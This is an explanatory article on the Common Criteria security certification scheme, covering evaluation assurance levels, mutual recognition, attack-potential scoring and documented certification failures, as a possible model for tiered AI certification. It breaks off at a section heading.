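# Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels as a template for tiered AI certification

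## How does a product get a Common Criteria certificate, and who accepts it?

The Common Criteria (CC), or ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for specifying and evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart card chips. A laboratory examines the product, then a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Within limits, 36 countries have agreed to accept one another's certificates. Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Proposals for certifying AI systems have adopted the idea of graded assurance, and whether it suits them depends largely on how it works in the CC.

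The standard exists because buyers can check few of a vendor's security claims themselves. A firewall vendor may tell a government department that the product blocks what it should, that only administrators can change its settings, and that its encryption is sound. The department rarely has the source code, the specialists or the months needed for a serious examination. If every government did its own examination, a vendor selling to ten governments would have the same product examined ten times.

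By the early 1990s, governments were using three sets of criteria to evaluate computer security. The US Department of Defense had its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the Orange Book), from which Canada had derived CTCPEC. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK had written a European counterpart, ITSEC. The six governments merged the three sets into the Common Criteria in the mid-1990s. According to the Common Criteria Portal, the standard's official website, they wanted to spare vendors in international markets a repeat evaluation. ISO adopted the text as a standard in 1999. Mutual acceptance of certificates had begun in March 1998, when eleven European states agreed to recognise each other's ITSEC certificates, according to *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* from BSI, Germany's federal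 office for information security. A wider arrangement for Common Criteria certificates followed in May 2000. The fifth ISO edition dates from May 2026, but evaluations move to new editions slowly, and some that finished in 2026 used a version from 2017.

### What the laboratory evaluates, and against what

An evaluation covers one version of one product in one configuration, called the *target of evaluation*. A firewall with a later software release, or with a feature switched on that was off during the tests, is strictly speaking a different target.

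The vendor sets out its claims in a *security target*, which describes what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions (for example, that the device is kept in a locked room). The security target also lists two sorts of requirements, drawn mostly from catalogues in the standard. Functional requirements specify what the product must do, such as authenticate administrators before they change anything. Assurance requirements specify how someone checks that it does, including which design documents the vendor hands over, how much the laboratory tests and how hard it looks for weaknesses. Assurance here means justified confidence that the claims are true, however modest or ambitious they are. The seven levels are ready-made packages of assurance requirements, so a high level does not by itself mean that the product has many security functions.

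Because the vendor writes the security target, the certificates of two firewalls may cover quite different security claims. A *protection profile* addresses this by providing a reusable set of requirements for a type of product. A buyer can then ask for any firewall that meets the profile and know what the certificate covers. A profile that governments, vendors and laboratories write jointly, along with the tests that go with it, is called a *collaborative protection profile* (cPP). The first part of the ISO standard introduces profiles and security targets.

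### One certification from start to finish

On 25 June 2026 the United States certified version 24.4R2 of Junos OS, the operating system of Juniper's network equipment, on three router models and three switch models. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a joint effort of the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the US scheme. Most of what follows comes from NIAP's validation report on the product (2026).

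The vendor, HPE Juniper Networking, supplied a security target and a guide to configuring the devices as evaluated. It claimed conformance to the December 2023 collaborative protection profile for network devices, a module for MACsec (encryption of traffic on a link between two neighbouring devices) and a package for SSH (encrypted remote login). It therefore claimed that the devices log security events with the time, user and outcome, let an administrator verify the digital signature on an update before installing it, and end a session after a set period of inactivity.

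Juniper then hired a laboratory, Acumen Security of Rockville, Maryland. In the US scheme, the vendor chooses an accredited commercial laboratory and pays it for the evaluation. This gives laboratories a reason to keep vendors content, and the government scheme's review is the main check on that incentive.

Acumen first checked that the security target was consistent and complete. It read the instructions for users and administrators and the design documentation, which for this product was a functional specification inside the security target. It ran the tests that the profile, the module and the package prescribe. The prescribed activities did not require Juniper to show evidence of its own testing.

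Acumen also searched for vulnerabilities in public sources, including the US National Vulnerability Database and Juniper's own security advisories, four times between September 2025 and June 2026. Its fourteen search terms ranged from the model names to the version of OpenSSL (an encryption library) inside the product. It ran vulnerability tests too, and found no open vulnerability that applied. NIAP cautions that the evaluation did not specifically search for vulnerabilities that were not "obvious". Under the evaluation methodology, a vulnerability is obvious if an attacker could easily exploit it with minimal understanding of the product, technical sophistication and resources. A department therefore learns rather little from the evaluation about whether the product would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

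The certification body, NIAP, handles the last step. It assigned validators from the MITRE Corporation, who gave guidance during the evaluation, went through the individual work units in Acumen's technical report and concluded that its findings were accurate and its conclusions justified. The report credits six people at MITRE and two at the laboratory. NIAP publishes the certificate, the security target, its own validation report and an account of the prescribed checks. The full technical report and the detailed test report stay confidential, so an outsider can see what Acumen tested and that everything passed, but not all of the evidence.

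The NIAP (2026) certificate applies only to one version of a product in its evaluated configuration, and it is neither a government endorsement nor a warranty. Its assurance level field reads "PP Compliant", where older American certificates would have had a number.

The evaluation excludes telnet, FTP, the super-user and root accounts, SNMP, which is a common protocol for monitoring network devices, and J-Web, Juniper's browser interface for managing them. A buyer who uses J-Web is therefore running the certified product in an uncertified way, and would have to read the validation report to find out. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, a certificate must always come with a certification report and a security target. This is presumably so that buyers can check for such limits.

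### Who accepts the certificate

Juniper sells its routers in many countries, and the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) makes an American certificate useful in Tokyo or Berlin. Authorising members of the CCRA run certification schemes whose certificates the other members accept, while consuming members accept certificates without issuing any. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 authorising members, from Australia to the United States. There are also 18 consuming members, including five that joined between December 2024 and August 2025. The Portal's *News and Events* announced that the last of these, Cyprus, brought the total membership to 36.

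Countries also switch between issuing certificates and only accepting them. The UK, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those of other members. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to cybersecurity as a whole, that British vendors and buyers showed limited demand, and that running a scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. New Zealand made the same change in 2021.

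Accepting a foreign certificate means trusting a foreign certification body, so the members check one another. *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, describes the procedure. A country that wants to become an authorising member goes through a "shadow certification", in which an audit team from other members visits and follows at least two candidate certifications. Members are then reassessed regularly. These reassessments are voluntary under the arrangement, though CSEC describes them as something every authorising member undergoes. The checks cover the scheme's competence and a sample of its work. Nobody repeats the evaluation of each product, because the arrangement exists to avoid that.

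Members can make exceptions for national security. A member may decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its own law, in particular when it wants to use the product to protect classified information. Governments can therefore still do their own checks in the cases they care about most.

Since June 2019, the Common Criteria portal has moved certificates to an archive five years after issue unless the certification body extends them.

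### The EAL2 limit

Under the arrangement of 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. In September 2014 they replaced it with a narrower one. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* and the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* (2024), members now recognise a certificate in full if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, whose assurance activities may come from levels up to EAL4. Without such a profile, they recognise only EAL1 and EAL2, and treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2. In both cases they also recognise requirements for flaw remediation, meaning the vendor's procedures for receiving reports of security flaws and fixing them.

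In September 2023 the Dutch scheme certified a Fox-IT data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, at EAL7 with additional requirements. EAL7 is the highest level, but under the CCRA the other members only have to treat the device as an EAL2 product.

The members had settled on this direction at a meeting in Paris on 17 September 2012. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* noted that governments, vendors and laboratories increasingly wanted to write protection profiles together and that several nations intended to use such profiles in procurement. All the members agreed on the concept and expected it to help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". The committee also wanted the profiles to support fair competition, with vendors and laboratories able to influence their content. However, two nations, which the committee did not name,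 disagreed with limiting recognition to EAL2 where no collaborative profile existed.

Distrust between members may explain why the limit was lowered when the aim was better profiles. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), from the testing company atsec, inferred that some nations no longer trusted other nations' certificates up to the levels they used to accept, and called this a failure of the committee to set a common standard. Because atsec runs evaluation laboratories, it has a commercial interest in evaluations above EAL2, and the committee itself said nothing so harsh. But the inference is hard to dismiss, since members who were confident in each other's EAL4 certificates would have had little reason to stop recognising them. Another possibility is that members doubted the comparability of foreign laboratories' results more than the laboratories' honesty or skill. The generic levels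 leave much to evaluators' judgement, so two competent laboratories may do rather different work on similar products. A profile with prescribed tests leaves less to their judgement.

The objection that has held up best is practical. A government can only ask for a product that conforms to a profile if somebody has written the profile, and atsec (2012) thought it unlikely that every type of product governments buy would ever have one. Technical communities have since published collaborative profiles for network devices, firewalls, disk encryption, databases and printers, among others. But the work is slow, and the community for application software, which put its description of the security problem out for comment in April 2017, was still circulating drafts for review in June 2021. If no profile covers a product type, an international buyer can rely on the certificate only up to EAL2 and must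 decide for itself whether to trust the product further.

### The European scheme

The European Union now has its own certification scheme that uses the Common Criteria, the EUCC. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since 27 February 2025, according to *EUCC in Application!* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EUCC replaces the member states' national schemes, which, according to CSEC, could issue no new certificates after 27 February 2026. The changeover is visible in atsec's list of certificates for products it has evaluated. Two Swedish certificates date from 26 February 2026, a day before the deadline, and the next European entry, in April, is an EUCC certificate. The EUCC entries still carry levels such as EAL2+ or EAL4+, while the American entries from the same months have only "PP".

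This caused a problem under the CCRA, which requires a government body to perform or supervise certifications. The EUCC lets private companies act as certification bodies, and their certificates would not have met the CCRA's terms. CSEC says private companies take over the work entirely, but that may describe Sweden better than the whole Union, since ENISA spoke of member states delivering certificates through their national authorities.

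In a March 2025 statement on the coexistence of the two systems, the CCRA Management Committee allowed a private body to put the CCRA mark on an EUCC certificate if the government organisation that represents its country in the CCRA approves. In Sweden that organisation is CSEC, which first licenses the certification body and the laboratory. Both must already be accredited, and they submit the documents of a pilot certification so that CSEC can judge their technical competence. CSEC then examines each certificate for which the body wants the mark, including the laboratory's technical report. It can do this during the evaluation, at the end, or after the body has issued the European certificate.

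If CSEC refuses the mark, the EUCC certificate remains valid throughout the EU, but authorities in countries such as the US and Japan have not agreed to recognise it. If CSEC grants the mark, the certificate is recognised under the usual CCRA terms, so an EAL4+ certificate with no collaborative protection profile keeps its level within the EU and counts as EAL2 in CCRA countries outside the EU.

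## What does each assurance level require, and what does the number mean?

When a CCRA country treats an EAL4+ certificate as EAL2, it disregards part of the laboratory's work, including any findings from the source code. Each level is a package of requirements, known in the standard as *assurance components*. These fall into six classes: development evidence (design documents and source code), guidance for users and administrators, life-cycle support (how the developer builds, protects and delivers the product), the security target, tests, and vulnerability analysis.

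Each class contains families of increasingly strict components, and a level takes at most one component from each family. The family for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, runs from AVA_VAN.1, a search for publicly known weaknesses, to AVA_VAN.5, a methodical search in which the evaluator assumes a very capable attacker. EAL1 has 13 components and EAL4 has 24. EAL7 has only 26, because the upper levels mostly replace components with stricter ones. The table below summarises the packages as Common Criteria (2022) defines them.

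| Level | Official name | Design evidence from the developer | Testing | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic specification of the interfaces | Laboratory's own tests | Basic, based on a survey of publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Adds a security architecture description and a basic design | Developer's tests, a sample of which the laboratory repeats, plus the laboratory's own | Basic |
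| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller specification and an architectural design | Adds an analysis of what the tests cover, and tests against the design | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete interface specification, modular design and source code | As EAL3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal specification and design, well-structured internals | Tests of individual modules | Moderate |
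| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of selected security policies | More rigorous coverage | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design | Tests down to the code; the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | High |

A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. EAL2 requires the developer's design information and test results, but should not demand more effort from the developer than good commercial practice does. From EAL3, the laboratory also examines how the developer protects the site where it builds the product. For example, one item on a sample checklist in the evaluation methodology is whether the fence around the premises is high enough.

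At EAL4, the developer must provide the source code for all the security functions, though the evaluators need to examine only part of it. According to Common Criteria, this is the highest level that is likely to be economical for an existing product line. This is probably because a developer can write missing documents for a finished product, but EAL5 also has requirements for how the product is built, so a vendor with badly structured code would have to rewrite it.

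EAL5 also requires a semi-formal design, which uses a notation with restricted syntax and defined meanings, such as a state-transition diagram. Two engineers are less likely to interpret it differently than an informal design written in ordinary prose. A formal notation adds rules of inference, so people or software can prove statements about the design. EAL6 requires a formal model only of selected security policies. For a data diode like Fox-IT's, the obvious policy to model is that data flows in only one direction.

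EAL7 also requires a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and the developer must show that they correspond. It assumes the same attacker as EAL6, so the extra assurance comes from proof and fuller testing. In practice, EAL7 suits only products with tightly focused security functions, such as data diodes. A general-purpose operating system is a much poorer candidate.

### The plus sign

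A vendor can go beyond a level by adding a component from a family that the level leaves out, or by replacing a component with a stricter one from the same family. This is called *augmentation*, and vendors mark it with a plus sign after the level. The vendor must justify what it adds. It cannot drop a component and claim, say, "EAL4 minus source code".

A plus sign after a level means that requirements were added to it. None of the seven levels includes flaw remediation, so vendors often add it, and EAL4 with flaw remediation becomes EAL4+. EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 is also EAL4+, but that product has to resist the same attacker as one at EAL7. A buyer who sees only "EAL4+" cannot tell the two apart. The EUCC deals with this by always stating the AVA_VAN level, which also determines whether a certificate is "substantial" or "high", as the testing company QIMA explains in *Mapping EUCC to Common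 Criteria*.

### How a laboratory scores an attack

The terms "basic", "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high" refer to ranges on a points scale called *attack potential*. If a laboratory finds a way to defeat a product's security functions, it scores the effort the attack requires using the five factors in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

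Time covers everything from finding the weakness to completing the attack. Expertise is general skill with the type of product or attack, while knowledge of the product concerns its particular design, from public manuals to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know. The window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs. It counts as easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. Equipment includes software. A downloaded tool is standard, but an extensive attack program that somebody has to write is specialised.

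The total determines which levels the product fails:

| Score | Attack potential required | Levels a product fails if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | EAL1 to EAL7 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 to EAL7 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL5 to EAL7 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | None |

In the methodology's example, users log in at a terminal with a number of at least four digits, and nobody can make more than five guesses every five minutes. Excluding repeated digits and simple sequences leaves 5,026 four-digit numbers, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with no equipment can do that. Common Criteria gives the attack 1 point, although its own table seems to give 2 because easy access adds one. With either score, the login mechanism fails at every level.

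A harder attack shows how the levels differ. Suppose an expert takes three weeks to find a flaw in a firewall and use it to get past the filter. The expert works from public information, needs less than a day of access to the firewall, and has to write an extensive attack program. The third column of the next table shows the score for this attack, and the fourth shows the score if a less skilled attacker uses AI and needs a week.

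| Factor | Possible points | Expert, three weeks | Proficient attacker with AI, one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke types) | 4 | 4 |
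| Total | | 15 (moderate) | 9 (basic) |

At 15 points, the expert's attack requires moderate attack potential. A firewall at EAL4 has to withstand only enhanced-basic attackers, so the laboratory can pass it with the flaw still there, as a "residual vulnerability". At EAL5, the firewall would fail because of the same flaw. An EAL4 laboratory might not test for the flaw at all. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators are not expected to test for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit.

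### The same attack with AI

With AI the score falls to 9, and the unchanged firewall now fails every level. Nine is the top of the basic range and evaluators may choose intermediate values, so another laboratory might arrive at 10 and still pass the firewall at EAL3. It would fail at EAL4 with either score. One of the two changes alone is enough to make it fail EAL4, because an expert who needs only a week scores 12, and so does a proficient attacker who needs three weeks. If the AI also writes the attack program, an evaluator could reasonably count the equipment as standard, which lowers the score to 5.

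Evaluators could score the attack this way under the existing rules. They already use the lower-scoring combination when one factor can substitute for another, and the methodology allows for freely distributed tools that need little expertise. Common Criteria also states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting. Time and expertise, the factors that AI affects most directly, account for up to 27 of the 57 available points.

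There is good reason to expect lower scores, though the size of the drop in the example is an assumption. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that attack tools had already let people with little skill do damage, and that most of today's AI systems, not only the frontier models, can carry out cyberattacks automatically. ENISA (2026) likewise finds that frontier models are shortening the path from discovering a flaw to exploiting it.

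CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws an average of seven days before a patch appears. In 2018 they took 63 days. The figure is suggestive, but it measures when attacks happen relative to patches, and an evaluator needs to know how much work an attack takes. A laboratory can't use it to decide whether three weeks should become one.

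AI also helps attackers less with some products than with others. It does not give them physical access to a device, and it is a poor substitute for bespoke laboratory equipment. This matters for smart cards and passport chips, for which laboratories use a separate scoring table. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft for the EUCC, evaluators add the points for working out an attack to the points for repeating it on another card.

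One rule in the draft could be useful for AI. It lets certification bodies set a date after which evaluators stop counting the time and expertise that went into inventing a new type of attack. The draft's definitions of expertise are harder to apply to AI. An expert can devise new attacks, while a proficient attacker can only adjust settings of the kind that user manuals describe. Neither definition covers someone who can't devise new attacks but has an AI system that can.

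### What the Common Criteria community said in 2026

Jeremy O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack-rating specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and devices. His *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (May 2026) lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. He also objects that people apply the smart card scoring to products it was never meant for, and that the scoring hardly considers multi-part attacks. His example is an exploit that chained four vulnerabilities to attack the protected environment on Qualcomm's phone chips. Each vulnerability was worth only 6 to 8 points in the phase of working out the attack.

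That autumn, the announcement of a panel at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, listed the "calculation of attack potential" among the things that AI is reshaping. In the abstract of *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, two officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers use AI to compare a patched program with the old version and find new vulnerabilities within minutes, and that products are becoming too complex for human evaluators to assess with the resources of a normal evaluation. Their colleague Mirko Malacario was calmer in *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), expecting roles and processes to evolve rather than be replaced.

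These abstracts identify the problem but don't propose new point values. The annex on vulnerability assessment, which contains the scoring guidance, was informative in the 2022 methodology but is normative in the edition ISO/IEC (2026) published in May. A separate standard under development will cover attack potential for deep learning systems.

A certificate from early 2022 can still be on the active list in late 2026, but its level reflects how difficult attacks were when the laboratory evaluated the product. If the laboratory found a 15-point attack on an EAL4 product, it was right to let the product pass, but the same attack might now score 9. Buyers cannot easily check this, because laboratories record their scores in the technical report, which the US scheme, for example, keeps confidential. Laboratories can use AI to find more flaws in new evaluations, but this doesn't help an existing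 certificate unless somebody repeats the vulnerability analysis. Until then, it is safer to read an old EAL4 certificate as a record of what the laboratory examined than as a statement about which attackers the product can withstand today.

### What the number leaves out

Even a new certificate is weaker evidence of security than readers might assume from its number, because the level measures how closely a laboratory examined the vendor's claims. A product with narrow claims can hold a high level, and narrow claims make that level easier to reach because the developer has less to specify and prove.

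An applet (a small program) on a passport chip might be certified at EAL5+, and a network switch at EAL1. The applet's developer might claim that it releases the holder's fingerprints only to authorised readers and that nobody can clone it. To check those few claims, the laboratory would have the source code and a semi-formal design, and would try attacks of at least moderate potential. The switch's developer might claim that it authenticates administrators, encrypts its management traffic, logs security events and verifies updates. To check all of those claims, the laboratory would run its own tests and search for known flaws.

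The two levels do not show whether the applet is more secure than the switch. The products protect different things in different surroundings, and the switch may have more security functions. It may even withstand an expert attacker, but EAL1 does not require the laboratory to check. EAL5+ also does not guarantee that the applet is free of serious flaws. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points to critical vulnerabilities in products with high assurance levels, including some that let attackers recover private keys.

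The number is more useful for comparing products that share a protection profile. If one firewall is evaluated at EAL2 and another at EAL4 under the same profile, the buyer knows that both meet the same minimum requirements and that a laboratory examined the second more thoroughly.

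## Did certification show that products were secure?

Critics questioned Common Criteria certificates almost as soon as governments began to issue them, around 2000. Windows 2000, which received an EAL4+ certificate in October 2002, was an early target. Microsoft had spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002).

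### Did evaluators check security or paperwork?

The Windows 2000 evaluation used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile required protection against "inadvertent or casual" attempts to breach security, but not against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people, and it did not fully cover malicious developers or administrators. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro explained that for buyers this meant keeping the machine off the internet, not running email, and installing software only from developers they trusted completely, which very few organisations probably did.

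Shapiro admitted that no better profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix systems and Linux met no higher standard. Evaluators at EAL4 do examine part of the source code, so he went too far in his other complaint, that EAL4 is a review of paperwork in which nobody has to look at the software. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people tend to overstate how much a level shows about a product's security. This is true, but it largely concedes Shapiro's main point that a level means little to a buyer who has not read the requirements behind it.

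Windows 2000 had at least met its weak requirements. A worse failure came to light in Britain, where the Ingenico i3300 card terminal did not meet the requirements it had supposedly passed. In 2008 the Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson reported in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* on two popular terminals, bought on eBay, into which shoppers typed their card PINs. British bank cards exchanged card details and PINs with the terminals unencrypted, so a criminal with basic technical skills could record both and make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card. The protection profile for such terminals required them to detect a tap with high probability or to respond so that it did no harm, but tapping the Ingenico took a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

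The terminal was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and *SoK* (Patel, 2026) still calls it certified, but no government body had certified it. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had approved it on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name, and would not withdraw the approval afterwards. The case is therefore weak evidence against Common Criteria certificates, but it is better evidence about laboratories, because this one was licensed for Common Criteria work and passed the terminal when no certification body was checking.

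In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) blamed the incentives. The National Security Agency had evaluated products itself under the Orange Book, but a Common Criteria vendor chooses and pays its own laboratory, so it has a reason to pick one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. A lax laboratory can lose its licence, but the researchers knew of no case of this happening, and laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. The certification body is meant to catch lax work, but its staff mostly read what the laboratory sends them and may not notice an attack that the laboratory didn't try.

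Vendors can also influence the result by narrowing what the laboratory examines. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera whose certification report claimed that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. Certification bodies sometimes object to a narrow scope. Patel found a published security target whose revision history shows that the vendor expanded the evaluated part of the product in response to the certifier's comments.

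#### Two flaws in Infineon chips

Security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had two flaws that narrow claims and absent certifiers do not explain. The first, ROCA, let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public key, without touching the device. CRoCS, the Masaryk University research centre that helped to find ROCA, says in its *Public disclosure* that the flaw had been present in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. It went unnoticed for about five years, until the researchers found it in January 2017. They made it public that October. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates to ROCA, which suggests that at least 16 evaluations missed it. They also found 119 more certificates that refer to those 16, so the true number may be much higher, although a reference does not prove that a product uses the flawed code.

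The second flaw, EUCLEAK, went unnoticed for longer, through 14 years and about 80 evaluations. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed that it let someone with physical access to an affected device extract the device's secret key. According to Roche's paper, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024), the evaluations applied AVA_VAN.4 to one type of chip and the strictest component, AVA_VAN.5, to the others.

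The laboratories probably did not search the same code from scratch 80 times. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a laboratory can reuse part of an earlier evaluation when products share components. Reuse saves money, but one laboratory's mistake can then carry over into many certificates.

#### What defenders can say

Laboratories that evaluate smart cards and similar chips at these levels attack the chip itself as well as reading documents. The chips are hard to attack. Roche first had to work out Infineon's code on a more open card with a similar chip. Researchers who broke the chip in Google's Titan security key did much the same, because attacking a commercial chip directly is usually very difficult. EUCLEAK also requires expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill, and NinjaLab advised people that using an affected security key was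 still safer than using none.

Evaluators of ordinary products also do hands-on testing. Patel, who used to evaluate network and server products at an American laboratory, describes building broken certificate chains to see whether a device rejects them for the right reason. He also describes a typical mismatch, where the security target lists twelve combinations of encryption algorithms but the device offers nine.

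In *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, NIAP officials said that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. The officials had an interest in saying so, and a vendor could also deal with a flaw by removing the affected function from the evaluation. GAO found that NIAP had never collected data on flaws and fixes. Nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors made such data hard to collect, so the best evidence for the scheme stayed with the laboratories.

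The other defence is that certifiers state the limits of their certificates, and BSI does so as plainly as NIAP. They therefore did not make false promises, but buyers rarely check what those limits are, and other people may be unable to. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks have cited certification against customers who disputed card transactions, often without disclosing the reports.

### What did it cost, and how long did it take?

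In the early 2000s, American laboratories estimated that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. These figures probably understate the vendor's burden. GAO (2006) reported that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could start, and that laboratories counted only the time after the vendor signed a contract. A Cisco manager said in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that 10 to 18 months was common and six would be ideal.

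Two newer sources give vaguer figures, and neither breaks them down by level. *Chain of trust* puts the cost of most evaluations at hundreds of thousands of euros. Patel gives a duration of "months to years" and a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, apparently relying on an earlier paper by the same Masaryk group. The Junos OS evaluation had no assurance level, and its searches for known vulnerabilities alone spanned nine months.

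The delay affected government buyers. Of 18 US agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the products on the official list were not the current versions, and 7 said that products they needed were missing. The certification body, NIAP, was also becoming a bottleneck. It lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005, and a new validator needed one to two years of training. By February 2006, 142 products were in evaluation. Shapiro granted that evaluation had some benefit but objected in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that it was not cost-effective.

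No laboratory seems to have published measured savings from AI tools. One plausible place for savings is the vendor's paperwork. Patel describes specifications assembled from datasheets. They explain what a product is for, but the evaluator needs to know what its interfaces do, and the specifications then go back and forth between vendor and laboratory. An AI system that drafted them from the source code might shorten this exchange, but the laboratory would still have to check them against the product.

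#### Why a patch leaves the certificate behind

The Windows 2000 certificate covered Service Pack 3 with one hotfix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*. When the next security patch came out, administrators had to choose between installing it and running a system that nobody had evaluated, or keeping the certified version with a known security hole.

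Vendors can update a certificate in two ways. For a minor change, the vendor writes an impact analysis. If the certification body accepts it, the body publishes a maintenance report that extends the certificate to the new version. After a major change, a laboratory must re-evaluate the product, but it can reuse its earlier results for the parts that have not changed.

When Roche disclosed the EUCLEAK flaw, Infineon had already written a patch, but it had not yet passed an evaluation. BSI later certified three Infineon security chips with updated software, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. Until then, customers who had to buy certified chips had to accept the flaw.

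Maintenance is quicker but harder for outsiders to trust. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products with vulnerabilities reported since certification. One update left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. For several updates, the stated justification was that the vulnerabilities lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but the reasoning appeared only in an unpublished impact analysis.

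Certificates expire, usually after five years, because attacks improve while the certified version stays the same. For products built in certified layers, such as an application on a chip, the German and Dutch certification bodies require re-evaluation of the oldest certificate in the chain every 18 months.

A fixed expiry date is a crude way to deal with security threats that change unpredictably. Murdoch and colleagues noted that by the time a PIN terminal's certificate expires, the manufacturer has probably discontinued the terminal, and suggested that advances in criminals' abilities should also trigger recertification. Early withdrawal does not seem to solve the problem. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and only two of them belonged to products with a published vulnerability.

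### Were results from different laboratories comparable?

Little direct evidence supports the doubts about comparability that probably led to the EAL2 limit. Measuring the problem would require giving the same product to several laboratories and comparing their reports, which are confidential. Janovsky and colleagues add that the laboratory that did the first evaluation usually does the later ones too, so a second laboratory rarely checks its work.

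The United States responded to these doubts by dropping the levels. Every product of a given type has to meet the same protection profile, under a rule NIAP calls exact conformance. The security target has to match it requirement by requirement, and the vendor can choose only among options the profile allows. In one prescribed test, the evaluator offers a device one encryption algorithm at a time, checks which ones it accepts, and compares the result with the security target. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria added exact conformance.

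Buyers benefit considerably. Two American certificates issued for the same type of product under the same version of a profile now cover the same core requirements, and anyone can read which tests the laboratories had to run. A vendor can't quietly leave out a function that the profile requires. Laboratories also have less room to win customers by doing less work.

Even a prescribed test requires some judgement. Patel gives the example of a device that correctly rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recorded traffic shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, so a reviewer can see that the device refused the login but not why. The reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

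The American scheme gave up depth. The Junos OS evaluation didn't require the source code or the modular design that a laboratory examines at EAL4, and it assumed a weaker attacker. Under exact conformance, a product is evaluated against all of the profile's requirements and nothing more, so a vendor whose product exceeds them can't use the certificate to show it. Some products don't fit the profile at all, such as a software agent that depends on its host computer when the profile describes a self-contained appliance.

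This was probably a good trade-off for a router that a department wants to compare with five others, but it would be a bad one for a passport chip, and deeper evaluation has continued mainly for chips of that kind. *Chain of trust* reports that half of the certificates active in November 2023 were at EAL4 or above, and that 72% of those were for smart cards.

### Do products with higher levels have fewer known flaws?

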